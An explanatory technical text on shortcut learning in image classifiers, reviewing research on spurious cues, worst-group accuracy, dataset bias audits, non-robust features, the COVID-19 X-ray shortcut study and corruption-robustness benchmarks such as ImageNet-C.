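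Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, looked for the easiest task on which training still goes wrong. In their tasks, a simple linear boundary on the core feature predicts the label perfectly and a spurious cue is only partly reliable, so a classifier that uses the cue can't be doing so because the core feature is inaccurate or complicated. Linear classifiers still relied on the cue, and the more strongly it correlated with the label in training, the worse they did when it was reversed. The paper traces this to two kinds of imbalance between the majority of examples, where the cue is right, and the minority, where it is wrong.

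The geometric skew concerns the size of the weights. Separating a larger set of examples takes larger weights, probably because a larger set includes more hard cases. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the size of the weights needed to separate all the examples using core features only, and $\|w_{\min}\|$ the size needed for the minority alone. For parcels, the second would cover only 400 photographs instead of 4,000. A classifier can therefore use the cue for the majority and small core weights for the rest. That takes less weight in total, and this kind of training, if it runs long enough, converges to the separating classifier with the smallest weights. With $r=\|w_{\min}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ and a cue that takes the values $\pm1$, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the weight on the cue satisfies

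$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the cue's weight is at least 0.6. If $r$ is 0.9, it is at most about 0.11.

The statistical skew appears even when the cue saves no weight. At the start of training, every example has about the same loss, so each pulls on the weights about equally. If the cue has size $B$ and is right with probability $p$, the first update pushes its weight by an amount proportional to

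$$pB-(1-p)B=(2p-1)B$$

which is $0.8B$ for a cue that is right 90% of the time. Later updates can undo this, but they shrink as the loss falls. In the paper's bounds, the cue's influence relative to the core features declines like $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. On that schedule, going from a thousand units of training to a million only halves it.

One experiment isolated this effect in neural networks by using two copies of a set of images, one with the cue matching the label and one with it reversed. The matching copy was then duplicated until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Duplicates add no new points to separate, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced one, both for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs.

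#### Large models and the minority examples

Deep networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example, which is called over-parameterisation. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested how this affects performance on minority examples. They trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with few blond men. They measured what amounts to worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of class and spurious feature the model classifies least accurately.

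With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was poor at every network size. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weighted the loss so that each group counted equally. The smallest network reached 74.4% accuracy on its worst group. Large networks got less than 40%, although they fitted every training example and had better average accuracy. They had memorised the blond men in the training set without learning a pattern that worked on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues found the same trend with simpler models on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds.

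Their explanation is that training favours solutions with less to memorise. In the parcel calculation, a rule based on the mat leaves 400 photographs (10%) to memorise. A rule based on the cardboard leaves 600 if the reading is 85% accurate, but only 200 if it is 95% accurate. The large network should therefore use the mat in the first case and the cardboard in the second, as in the table. In their simulations, bigger models did harm only when the majority was large enough and the cue was informative enough relative to the core feature.

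This predicts that discarding majority examples will help, because a network using the core rule then has fewer noisy cases to memorise. This helped on CelebA, where a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the training data reached 84.9% accuracy on its worst group.

#### Where the explanations differ

The studies begin from different assumptions about the features:

| Study | Core feature | Cue | Why training leads to the cue |
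| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shah and colleagues | Perfect but complex | Simple; perfect or 95% predictive | The simpler function is easier to reach |
| Nagarajan and colleagues | Perfect and simple | Partly reliable | It saves weight, and early updates absorb it |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Noisy | Less noisy, but wrong for a minority | It leaves fewer examples to memorise |

These explanations are largely compatible. In the linear models, using less weight and memorising fewer examples are closely related because memorising an example takes weight. But Shah's networks relied on the simple feature even when there was no minority, so skews cannot be the full explanation.

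The findings differ more sharply on proportions. Duplicating the majority tenfold, which is much like giving it ten times the weight, affected Nagarajan's networks. Sagawa and colleagues argue that such weights make no difference to the final classifier for a large enough linear model trained to the limit. The two results agree in theory, because the statistical skew fades with unlimited training. In practice training stops, so the proportions matter, but the CelebA results suggest that correcting them with weights alone isn't enough for a large network. The evidence supports the conclusion of Nagarajan and colleagues that no single mechanism explains reliance on cues.

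### When the cue is learned, and how much data it takes to displace it

More recent theory examines how a network learns the cue during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of updating parameters from small batches of examples. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input agrees with the label most of the time.

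The paper proves that the network's weights on this cue grow exponentially early in training. Once the network classifies the majority examples by a wide margin, learning slows and the core feature stays suppressed. If the cue is almost always right, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the cue is right and to zero where it is wrong. This happens even with enough data for the network to have learned the core feature if the cue had been absent. The full proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a constant share, such as the parcels' 10%, the paper has preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature but also retains the cue.

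Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, observed a similar slowdown in a network that classifies online comments as toxic or not. They measured how strongly each example influenced the parameter updates. For majority examples, this influence soon nearly vanished, so they could add little more to learning the core feature.

Li and colleagues also built artificial data with a cue that predicted the class correctly 90% of the time, 1,024 features of pure noise, and a core feature that could separate the classes perfectly. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, kept substantial weight on the cue until it had thousands of examples. Linear discriminant analysis, which models how the features are distributed within each class, put almost none on it with as few as 16 examples. Both methods used the same data, so the difference came from how they were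 trained. When Li and colleagues made the core feature four times as variable, linear discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression.

A cue doesn't always come first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for a simplified model in which the network behaves almost linearly during training. The cue is learned faster at the start if

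$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha-1)>\beta^{c}$$

where $\beta^{s}$ and $\beta^{c}$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and $\alpha$ expresses how often the cue agrees with the label. The factor $2\alpha-1$ is the one in Nagarajan's first update. At 90% agreement, the cue has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. At 60%, it has to be more than five times as strong.

How much data would displace the cue? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels. A rule $p$ takes $L(p)$ bits to describe, and each example takes a further $D(p)$ bits to make up for the rule's imperfect predictions. The total for $N$ examples is $L(p)+N\,D(p)$, so a complex but accurate rule overtakes a simple one at

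$$N=\frac{L(p_{\text{core}})-L(p_{\text{cue}})}{D(p_{\text{cue}})-D(p_{\text{core}})}$$

Encoding a parcel's label takes 0.469 bits on average given the mat, and 0.286 bits given a cardboard reading that is 95% accurate. If the cardboard rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the mat rule (an arbitrary figure), it needs fewer bits in total, for the rule and the labels together, once there are more than about 5,500 photographs. With a reading that is 85% accurate, a label takes 0.610 bits on average, so the cardboard rule needs more bits in total however many photographs there are.

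Marty and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the amount of data, above which a network can do better with a still more complicated rule that works out where a photograph came from and exploits the correlations there. For example, the rule could identify the packing table from the background and use whatever the mat indicates at that table. It would beat the cardboard rule in the first warehouse but might fail in the second. More data can therefore first displace a simple shortcut and later introduce a complex one. In tests on altered images of handwritten digits, the features that networks used changed with the amount of data as the theory predicted. Shah's networks seem to conflict with the theory, since they had enough data to learn the perfect features and still used the 95% one. The results could still fit the theory if the crossover lay at a larger number of examples.

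The choice of optimiser also affects which features a network learns, although the findings don't yet support a general rule. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), a three-layer network trained with SGD relied heavily on a simple cue. The same network trained with Adam, which adapts the size of each parameter's updates, learned more of the core feature and had higher test accuracy. But Shah and colleagues found extreme simplicity bias with several optimisers, so changing the optimiser doesn't reliably prevent it.

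The evidence on learning rates, which set the size of each update, is also mixed. Geirhos and colleagues associated large rates with learning simple patterns shared across examples. But *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports less reliance on spurious features at large rates. The proposed explanation is that mistakes on examples that contradict a spurious cue cause large updates, which reset the neurons that had come to rely on that cue.

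### Predictive features that people cannot see

People can see the mat in the company's photographs, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks also use patterns people cannot see. They started with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered almost imperceptibly so that a classifier gets them wrong.

They treat a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a number to each input, and write the two classes as $y=\pm1$. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

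$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ but doesn't meet the second for any $\gamma$. Such a feature needn't be an accident of data collection like the mat. It can predict the label reliably on unaltered images even though a tiny change to an image can reverse its prediction.

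To test whether networks can learn from such features alone, Ilyas and colleagues altered training photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", though it still looked like a dog. They did this to the whole training set, so the labels looked wrong to any person. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on the unaltered test photographs with their correct labels.

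| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Reduced ImageNet test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one fixed new class for each old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The bottom row is the most persuasive result. When dogs were always relabelled as cats, the network learned from everything visible in the training photographs to call a dog a cat. It could classify real dogs correctly only by using what the alterations had added.

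In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) objected that the alterations might also carry a little of the robust features, which would inflate the result for random classes. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the fixed-class version controls for this, because the robust features there point to the wrong answer. That reply seems enough to support the claim that networks can learn from non-robust features.

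Not all adversarial examples come from such features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that come from faults in one particular classifier. They don't fool other networks, and a new network can't learn anything from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes can exist, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), which reproduces their experiment, treats the two kinds separately.

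*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested how general robust and non-robust features are by using them in self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. Robust features worked almost as well there as natural images, but non-robust ones were hardly usable. The paper concludes that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts specific to one way of training than to real features of the images. The parcel company's classifier could still rely on them, because it is trained on labelled photographs, the setting in which these features do work. All these experiments used deliberate alterations, so they don't show whether an ordinary change of camera would disturb the same features.

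## Checking a dataset and a trained model for biased features

A company that has never thought about its packing mats would not know to test for them. An audit for biased features therefore starts by checking the dataset for possible ones, then tests whether the trained classifier uses them.

### Counting classes by circumstance

The simplest check needs no model. The company lists what it knows about how each photograph came about, such as the mat, the shift and the camera, and counts the damaged and undamaged parcels under each. If half of the 4,000 training photographs show damaged parcels, the counts might be:

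| | Damaged | Undamaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mat | 1,800 | 200 |
| No mat | 200 | 1,800 |
| Day shift | 1,940 | 1,930 |
| Night shift | 60 | 70 |
| Camera A | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Camera B | 0 | 0 |

The mat clearly correlates with damage. The shift gives almost no information about the label, but night photographs are scarce, and there are none from camera B. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, call these faults spurious correlation, low data drift and unseen data shift. They evaluated more than 100,000 models and found that several faults together usually did more harm than one, although adding a milder fault to a severe one tended to make little difference.

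Combinations are therefore worth counting too. If a tenth of the damaged parcels on the night shift have no mat, the company has six such photographs, too few for training or testing.

Medical datasets can be too large to go through by hand. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a free tool that computes summary statistics for a collection of X-rays and suggests a subset for people to review.

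### Predicting the source from the image

Counts cover only the attributes that someone recorded. Other differences between sources, such as different image compression software, can leave traces in the pixels. To look for such traces, a developer can train a second model to predict which source an image came from. If the sources were random samples from one distribution, no model could reliably beat chance on held-out images.

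*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) tested whether a classifier could tell which of twelve popular image datasets a picture came from. Torralba and Efros trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images from each dataset, and the best version was right for 39% of test images, compared with 8% for guessing. This was partly because the datasets had different purposes, with some covering whole scenes and others single objects. But a classifier also reached 61% on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, compared with 20% for guessing. One of the five had mostly side views, and another had many racing cars.

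Differences like these affected performance. When Torralba and Efros trained models to find images containing cars, the average score was 53.4% on a model's own dataset and 27.5% on the others. (The score is average precision, which is high when a model ranks images with cars above images without.)

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three much larger collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. After training on a million images from each, a network identified the correct collection for 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty people with a machine-learning background, who could browse the training images without a time limit, averaged 45.4%. As a control, they drew three sets at random from a single collection. The network could memorise which set each training image belonged to if there weren't too many images,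 but it did no better than chance on held-out images. So the 84.7% reflects real differences between the collections.

The networks may be telling the collections apart by traces of resizing rather than by what the images show. Liu and He argued that low-level traces such as compression were not the main reason for the networks' accuracy, because it stayed between 75% and 81% when they added noise, blur or colour changes to all the images. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, object that none of these changes removes the traces of resizing. Images in the three collections tend to have different original sizes, and converting them to a common size leaves faint patterns that depend on their original size. When Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained networks meaningless computer-generated textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels, the networks assigned 75–83% of them to DataComp,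 where that size is common.

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, approached the same question by keeping one kind of information from each image and training a new model on that alone. The two studies' results point in different directions:

| Information available | Study | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images | Zeng and colleagues | 82% |
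| Outlines of objects | Zeng and colleagues | 73% |
| A one-sentence caption | Zeng and colleagues | 64% |
| Average colour | Zeng and colleagues | 49% |
| Original images | Saleknia and Sabokrou | 84–87% |
| Images shrunk to 112 pixels, then enlarged to 224 | Saleknia and Sabokrou | 68–72% |
| Only the difference between an image and its resized copy | Saleknia and Sabokrou | 88–89% |
| Clusters of images with similar content, formed without source labels | Saleknia and Sabokrou | 47% |

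Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude from the clusters that the collections differ little in content. Clustering probably understates the difference, because it groups images by whatever varies most, which could be whether a scene is indoors or outdoors rather than which collection it came from. A caption contains no resizing traces, so most of the 64% must come from content. The difference images also contain some content, since resizing distorts an image most at the edges of objects. Shrinking an image to 112 pixels destroys real detail along with the traces. The collections seem to differ in both content and resizing traces, and accuracy doesn't measure how much each contributes.

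For the parcel company, the cause matters less, because a network can use resizing traces as a shortcut just as well as it can use a mat. The company could collect unlabelled photographs from the second warehouse and train a network to tell the two warehouses apart. High accuracy would indicate that the photographs differ, but it wouldn't show that the difference affects the damage classifier.

A more direct check is to predict the class using only information that should be irrelevant. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that test whether the sharpness or contrast of a chest X-ray predicts a COVID-19 diagnosis. Both predicted it in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The parcel company could cover every parcel with a grey rectangle of the same size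 and train a new network to predict damage from the rest of the photograph. If the mat were still visible, the network could be right about 90% of the time.

### Accuracy by group

The checks so far concern the data. To see whether its trained classifier depends on the mat, the company can divide its 1,000 test photographs by class and mat:

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
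| Damaged, mat | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Damaged, no mat | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Undamaged, no mat | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Undamaged, mat | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| All | 1,000 | 944 | 94.4% |

The average over the four groups is 80%, and the worst-group accuracy is 60%. The overall accuracy is so much higher because it weights each group by its share $w_g$ of the photographs, and the two easy groups make up 90% of them. In general,

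$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_g w_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g\;\ge\;\min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$ and the right-hand side is the worst-group accuracy. If a new warehouse changes only the shares, accuracy can't drop below 60%. With the mat down at random and half the parcels damaged, it would be 80%. With no mats at all it would be 79%, but the classifier would miss 40% of damaged parcels, compared with 5.8% in the first warehouse. These figures don't allow for the new camera, which could lower accuracy within each group.

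Worst-group accuracy is also imprecise when the worst group is small. With 50 photographs, the 95% margin of error around 60% is about 14 points either way. Taking the minimum also biases the estimate downward. If the true accuracy in both small groups were 62%, the lower of the two measured figures would average about 58%. The company can reduce both problems by photographing more parcels from the rare groups. The test set doesn't have to match the warehouse's proportions, because the company can apply the weights afterwards.

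Waterbirds, a common benchmark for this measure, has the same structure. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images made by pasting pictures of birds onto new backgrounds, such as lakes and bamboo forests. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset's four groups. Most waterbirds in the training set have water behind them and most landbirds have land, so the minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. A classifier with ordinary training tends to rely on the background and does poorly on these minority groups.

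A network with a poor worst-group score may still have learned something about birds. Yazdan Parast and colleagues build on earlier evidence that the layers before the last one can encode both the bird and the background. Much of the problem may then be how the last layer weighs them, and retraining only that layer can improve the score substantially.

### Changing the suspected feature

Something other than the mat could cause a gap between groups. For example, staff may be more likely to use a mat when a parcel is badly crushed, in which case the damaged parcels without one would have fainter dents. The company can test this by photographing the same parcels again with only the mat changed. Suppose it puts a mat under the 50 damaged parcels that had none, and accuracy on them rises from 60% to 88%. The mat then accounts for 28 of the 38 points between the two groups of damaged parcels,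 and something else, such as fainter dents, accounts for the other 10. Repeating the test with a brown mat would show whether the classifier responds to the blue mat or to any change under the parcel.

Removing a cue can give a different test result from hiding it. In the earlier calculation with an 85% accurate cardboard reading, the ideal rule always follows the mat. If every mat were removed, the rule would call every parcel undamaged and be right half the time. If the photographs were instead cropped so that nobody could tell whether there was a mat, the rule would use the cardboard and be right 85% of the time. A real network might do neither, since it has never seen photographs cropped like that.

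#### The dispute over texture and shape

The best-known experiment of this kind tests two broader features, shape and texture. In 2019, Geirhos and others made "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape. Many researchers concluded that such networks are biased towards texture.

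*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gives the usual score, called shape bias:

$$B_{\text{shape}}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ are the numbers of images the network classified by shape and by texture. Neither number includes images it assigned to a third class. The 100 test parcels whose mat contradicts their condition are a natural version of the same test. The classifier's answer matched the cardboard for 62 of them and the mat for 38, so its "cardboard bias" is 62%.

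The score measures which cue wins when two cues disagree. It doesn't measure how much accuracy the network would lose on ordinary images if one cue disappeared. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the second quantity is the better measure of reliance. They also criticise how the 2019 experiment worked:

- The textures contained colour and pieces of outline, so a network that chose the "texture" class may have used those.
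- The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it more of the image than the shape had.
- People answered by clicking on silhouettes of the classes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the objection about backgrounds. Erasing the texture outside the object changed the shape-bias scores of the same networks. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that many of the images don't show either cue clearly enough for people or networks to recognise it.

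Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time in 800 ordinary images and recorded the share of accuracy that remained. They smoothed away surface detail to weaken texture. They cut each image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape. Using a six-by-six grid disrupted local shape as well. Twenty people classified versions of the same images.

A ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened and 83% when overall shape was disrupted, but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. With local shape disrupted, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 trained with a more modern procedure kept 62%, so the weakness doesn't come from the architecture alone.

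The comparison between texture and shape is less convincing than the one between networks and people. In the paper's measurements, which used nearly the same settings, the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle even if it relied equally on texture and shape. The comparison between networks and people doesn't have this problem, because both saw the same altered images. It may still favour the networks somewhat, because another ResNet-50 had classified most of the images with high confidence.

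The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The older network lost little accuracy when its images' overall shape was scrambled, which fits the 2019 finding that such networks rely little on outlines. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call the small-scale structure they do use "texture" or "local shape". Neither answer necessarily applies to other fields, since Burgert and colleagues found that medical-imaging models relied more on colour and satellite-imaging models more on texture. For the parcels, changing the mat is a better test than any general score for shape.

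Weakening one feature at a time can also miss features that a network uses. If two features carry the same information, a network that uses both may keep most of its accuracy when it loses either one. Conflict tests show which of the two the network prefers, so it makes sense to run both kinds of test.

### What heat maps can add

Heat maps, or saliency maps, are popular because they highlight what supposedly mattered to a network without needing any new photographs, but they are easy to misread. The method that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used on X-ray classifiers, called Expected Gradients, shows why. It gives pixel $i$ of image $x$ the score

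$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

where $f$ is the network's output, $x'$ is a reference image drawn from a chosen set, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. In words, the method blends a reference image into the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way.

The factor $x_i-x'_i$ means that a pixel gets no score if it matches the references, however much the network depends on it. Suppose the references are photographs of undamaged parcels, few of which have a mat. The map for a photograph without a mat then highlights almost nothing where the mat would be, although the missing mat may be why the network called the parcel undamaged. Another set of references could give a different map, but DeGrave and colleagues checked for this and got similar maps with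 references from a different dataset.

Heat maps also show where a network responded but not what it responded to. Zeng and colleagues made heat maps for a network that predicted which web collection an image came from, and the maps highlighted objects such as a herd of elephants, or a table and chair. The network may have used the objects themselves, but it could have produced the same maps by relying on traces of resizing, which occur across the whole image, including the objects. Similarly, a highlight on a parcel could mean that the network responded to a dent or to the camera's noise pattern.

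A few reassuring heat maps are weak evidence. In an account by the University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2021), Janizek warns that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems only become clear over many. Heat maps are most useful for suggesting features that nobody thought to record. The auditor can then test those features by changing them.

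### An audit of COVID-19 X-ray classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues carried out most of these checks on networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Early in the pandemic, many papers reported that such networks were highly accurate. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the papers gave directions for building the models but not the trained models, so the team built its own from those directions. Its results therefore apply strictly to that way of building a classifier.

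Counting the diagnoses from each source would have revealed the bias in the dataset before training. The positive X-rays came from a public collection of 408 images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers. The negative ones came from a collection of 112,120 images from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The team also assembled a second dataset that looked safer because its positive and negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain.

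In the external test, networks trained on the first dataset did well on held-out images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish dataset also did much worse on the first, so drawing both classes from one region hadn't solved the problem. The Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

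A drop like this can have other causes, and the team tested two. The first was the networks' complexity, but simpler models had the same gap. The second was that the two datasets defined a positive case differently. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labelled positive may have had normal-looking lungs. The gap remained when the team counted only cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* later tested models on data from several hospitals, and its results also contradicted the high scores in many of the original papers.

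Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray, arrows, image edges and the diaphragm. The team then trained separate networks to make negative X-rays look like positive ones, and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but also the side markers and the borders of the images. The classifiers usually assigned the altered X-rays to the new class, so they relied on at least some of the altered features, but the test couldn't show which ones.

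To find out, the team changed one feature at a time. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, then compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The marker from the positive image raised the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only four of the random patches had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the classifiers could use the markers and the shoulders, but not how often those features determined the classification.

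DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from signs of disease. Half of the performance disappeared in the external test, and they argue that some of the remainder also came from shortcuts. Shoulder position, for example, differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, which would help if COVID-19 were more common among men there too. The team didn't measure how much of the remaining performance came from such features, so "a minority" is an inference. Still, a classifier can pass an external test partly by using a shortcut that works in both places.

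According to Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative X-rays. If the proportion of positive X-rays is also similar across hospitals, recognising the hospital does not help a network predict the diagnosis.

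## Measuring robustness to general perturbations

Testing for general perturbations takes less insight than testing for the mat, which someone first has to suspect. The company can run a program that adds noise or blur to its labelled photographs, then count the extra mistakes the classifier makes. It can measure the average error over a fixed list of changes, or look for the most harmful change to each photograph within some limit. A classifier can do well on one of these measures and very badly on the other.

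### Average error on corrupted images

The standard test of average error is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs:

| Category | Corruptions |
| --- | --- |
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
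| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 test corruptions has five severities, making 75 degraded versions of the test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions and supply four others, such as speckle noise, for development. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the 15 test corruptions include no occlusions, translations or rotations.

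Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a deep network from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. Suppose a model and a reference network have these error rates on one corruption:

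| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum over severities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 40% | 55% | 170 |
| Reference | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 350 |

The model's corruption error is 170/350, or 48.6%. The relative corruption error counts only the errors that the corruption adds, by subtracting the clean error at every severity:

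$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s}\bigl(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\bigr)}{\sum_{s}\bigl(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\bigr)}=\frac{170-50}{350-200}=80\%$$

The model makes less than half as many mistakes as the reference on corrupted images, but it already had much of that lead on clean images. Corruption raises the model's error by an average of 24 points and the reference's by 30, which is a much smaller difference.

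Corruption error compares the total number of mistakes, so it suits a user who expects noisy photographs. Relative corruption error is better for checking whether a new design copes with noise or is just more accurate in general, but it can penalise an improvement. If the model's clean error fell from 10% to 2% and its error on corrupted images stayed the same, its relative corruption error would rise from 80% to 107%.

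Hendrycks and Dietterich found this kind of disagreement in real networks. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, compared with 100% for AlexNet by definition, but its relative mCE was 105.0%. They concluded that several years of better architectures had barely changed corruption robustness in itself. The smaller ResNet-18 did worse than ResNet-50 on mCE (84.7%) but slightly better on relative mCE (103.9%).

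Both measures would make the mat-only shortcut look better than it is, as the lighting requirement did. Its error would stay at about 10% as long as the blue was visible, giving it a corruption error of 14% and a relative corruption error of zero when compared with the reference network above.

#### Changes that accuracy doesn't show

Corruption error counts mistakes, so it misses changes in individual answers that leave the total the same. To measure these changes, Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-P, which turns each photograph into a sequence of slightly different frames, for example by sliding it one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames on which the classifier's answer changes. ResNet-18's flip probability was 15.6% when the photographs gradually changed size. Another network, VGG-19, had a worse mCE than ResNet-18 but changed its answers less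 often.

A perturbation can also make a prediction less useful without making it wrong. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, note that a system may accept only predictions above some confidence threshold. If noise lowers the confidence of a correct prediction below that threshold, the system rejects it, even though accuracy is unchanged. For the parcel company, that could mean a person has to inspect another box.

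An image encoder, a network that converts images into lists of numbers (features) for other programs to use, can be tested without labels. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) compares an image's features before and after a perturbation for two families of encoders, CLIP and DINOv2. One of its measures is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. High similarity is only desirable if the features are useful, because an encoder that gave every image the same features would also score 1.

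### Accuracy under the worst bounded change

A worst-case test starts with a limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the change $\delta$. A photograph counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right for every change within the limit:

$$A_{\text{rob}}(\varepsilon)=\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\bigl[\,f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for all }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\,\bigr]$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the perturbation $\delta$, and $p$ determines how. With $p=\infty$, it is the largest change to any pixel value, so a limit of 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 lets every value change by up to 4. With $p=2$, it is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so a few pixels can change a lot if the others hardly change. The worst perturbation within the limit can differ from one photograph to the next.

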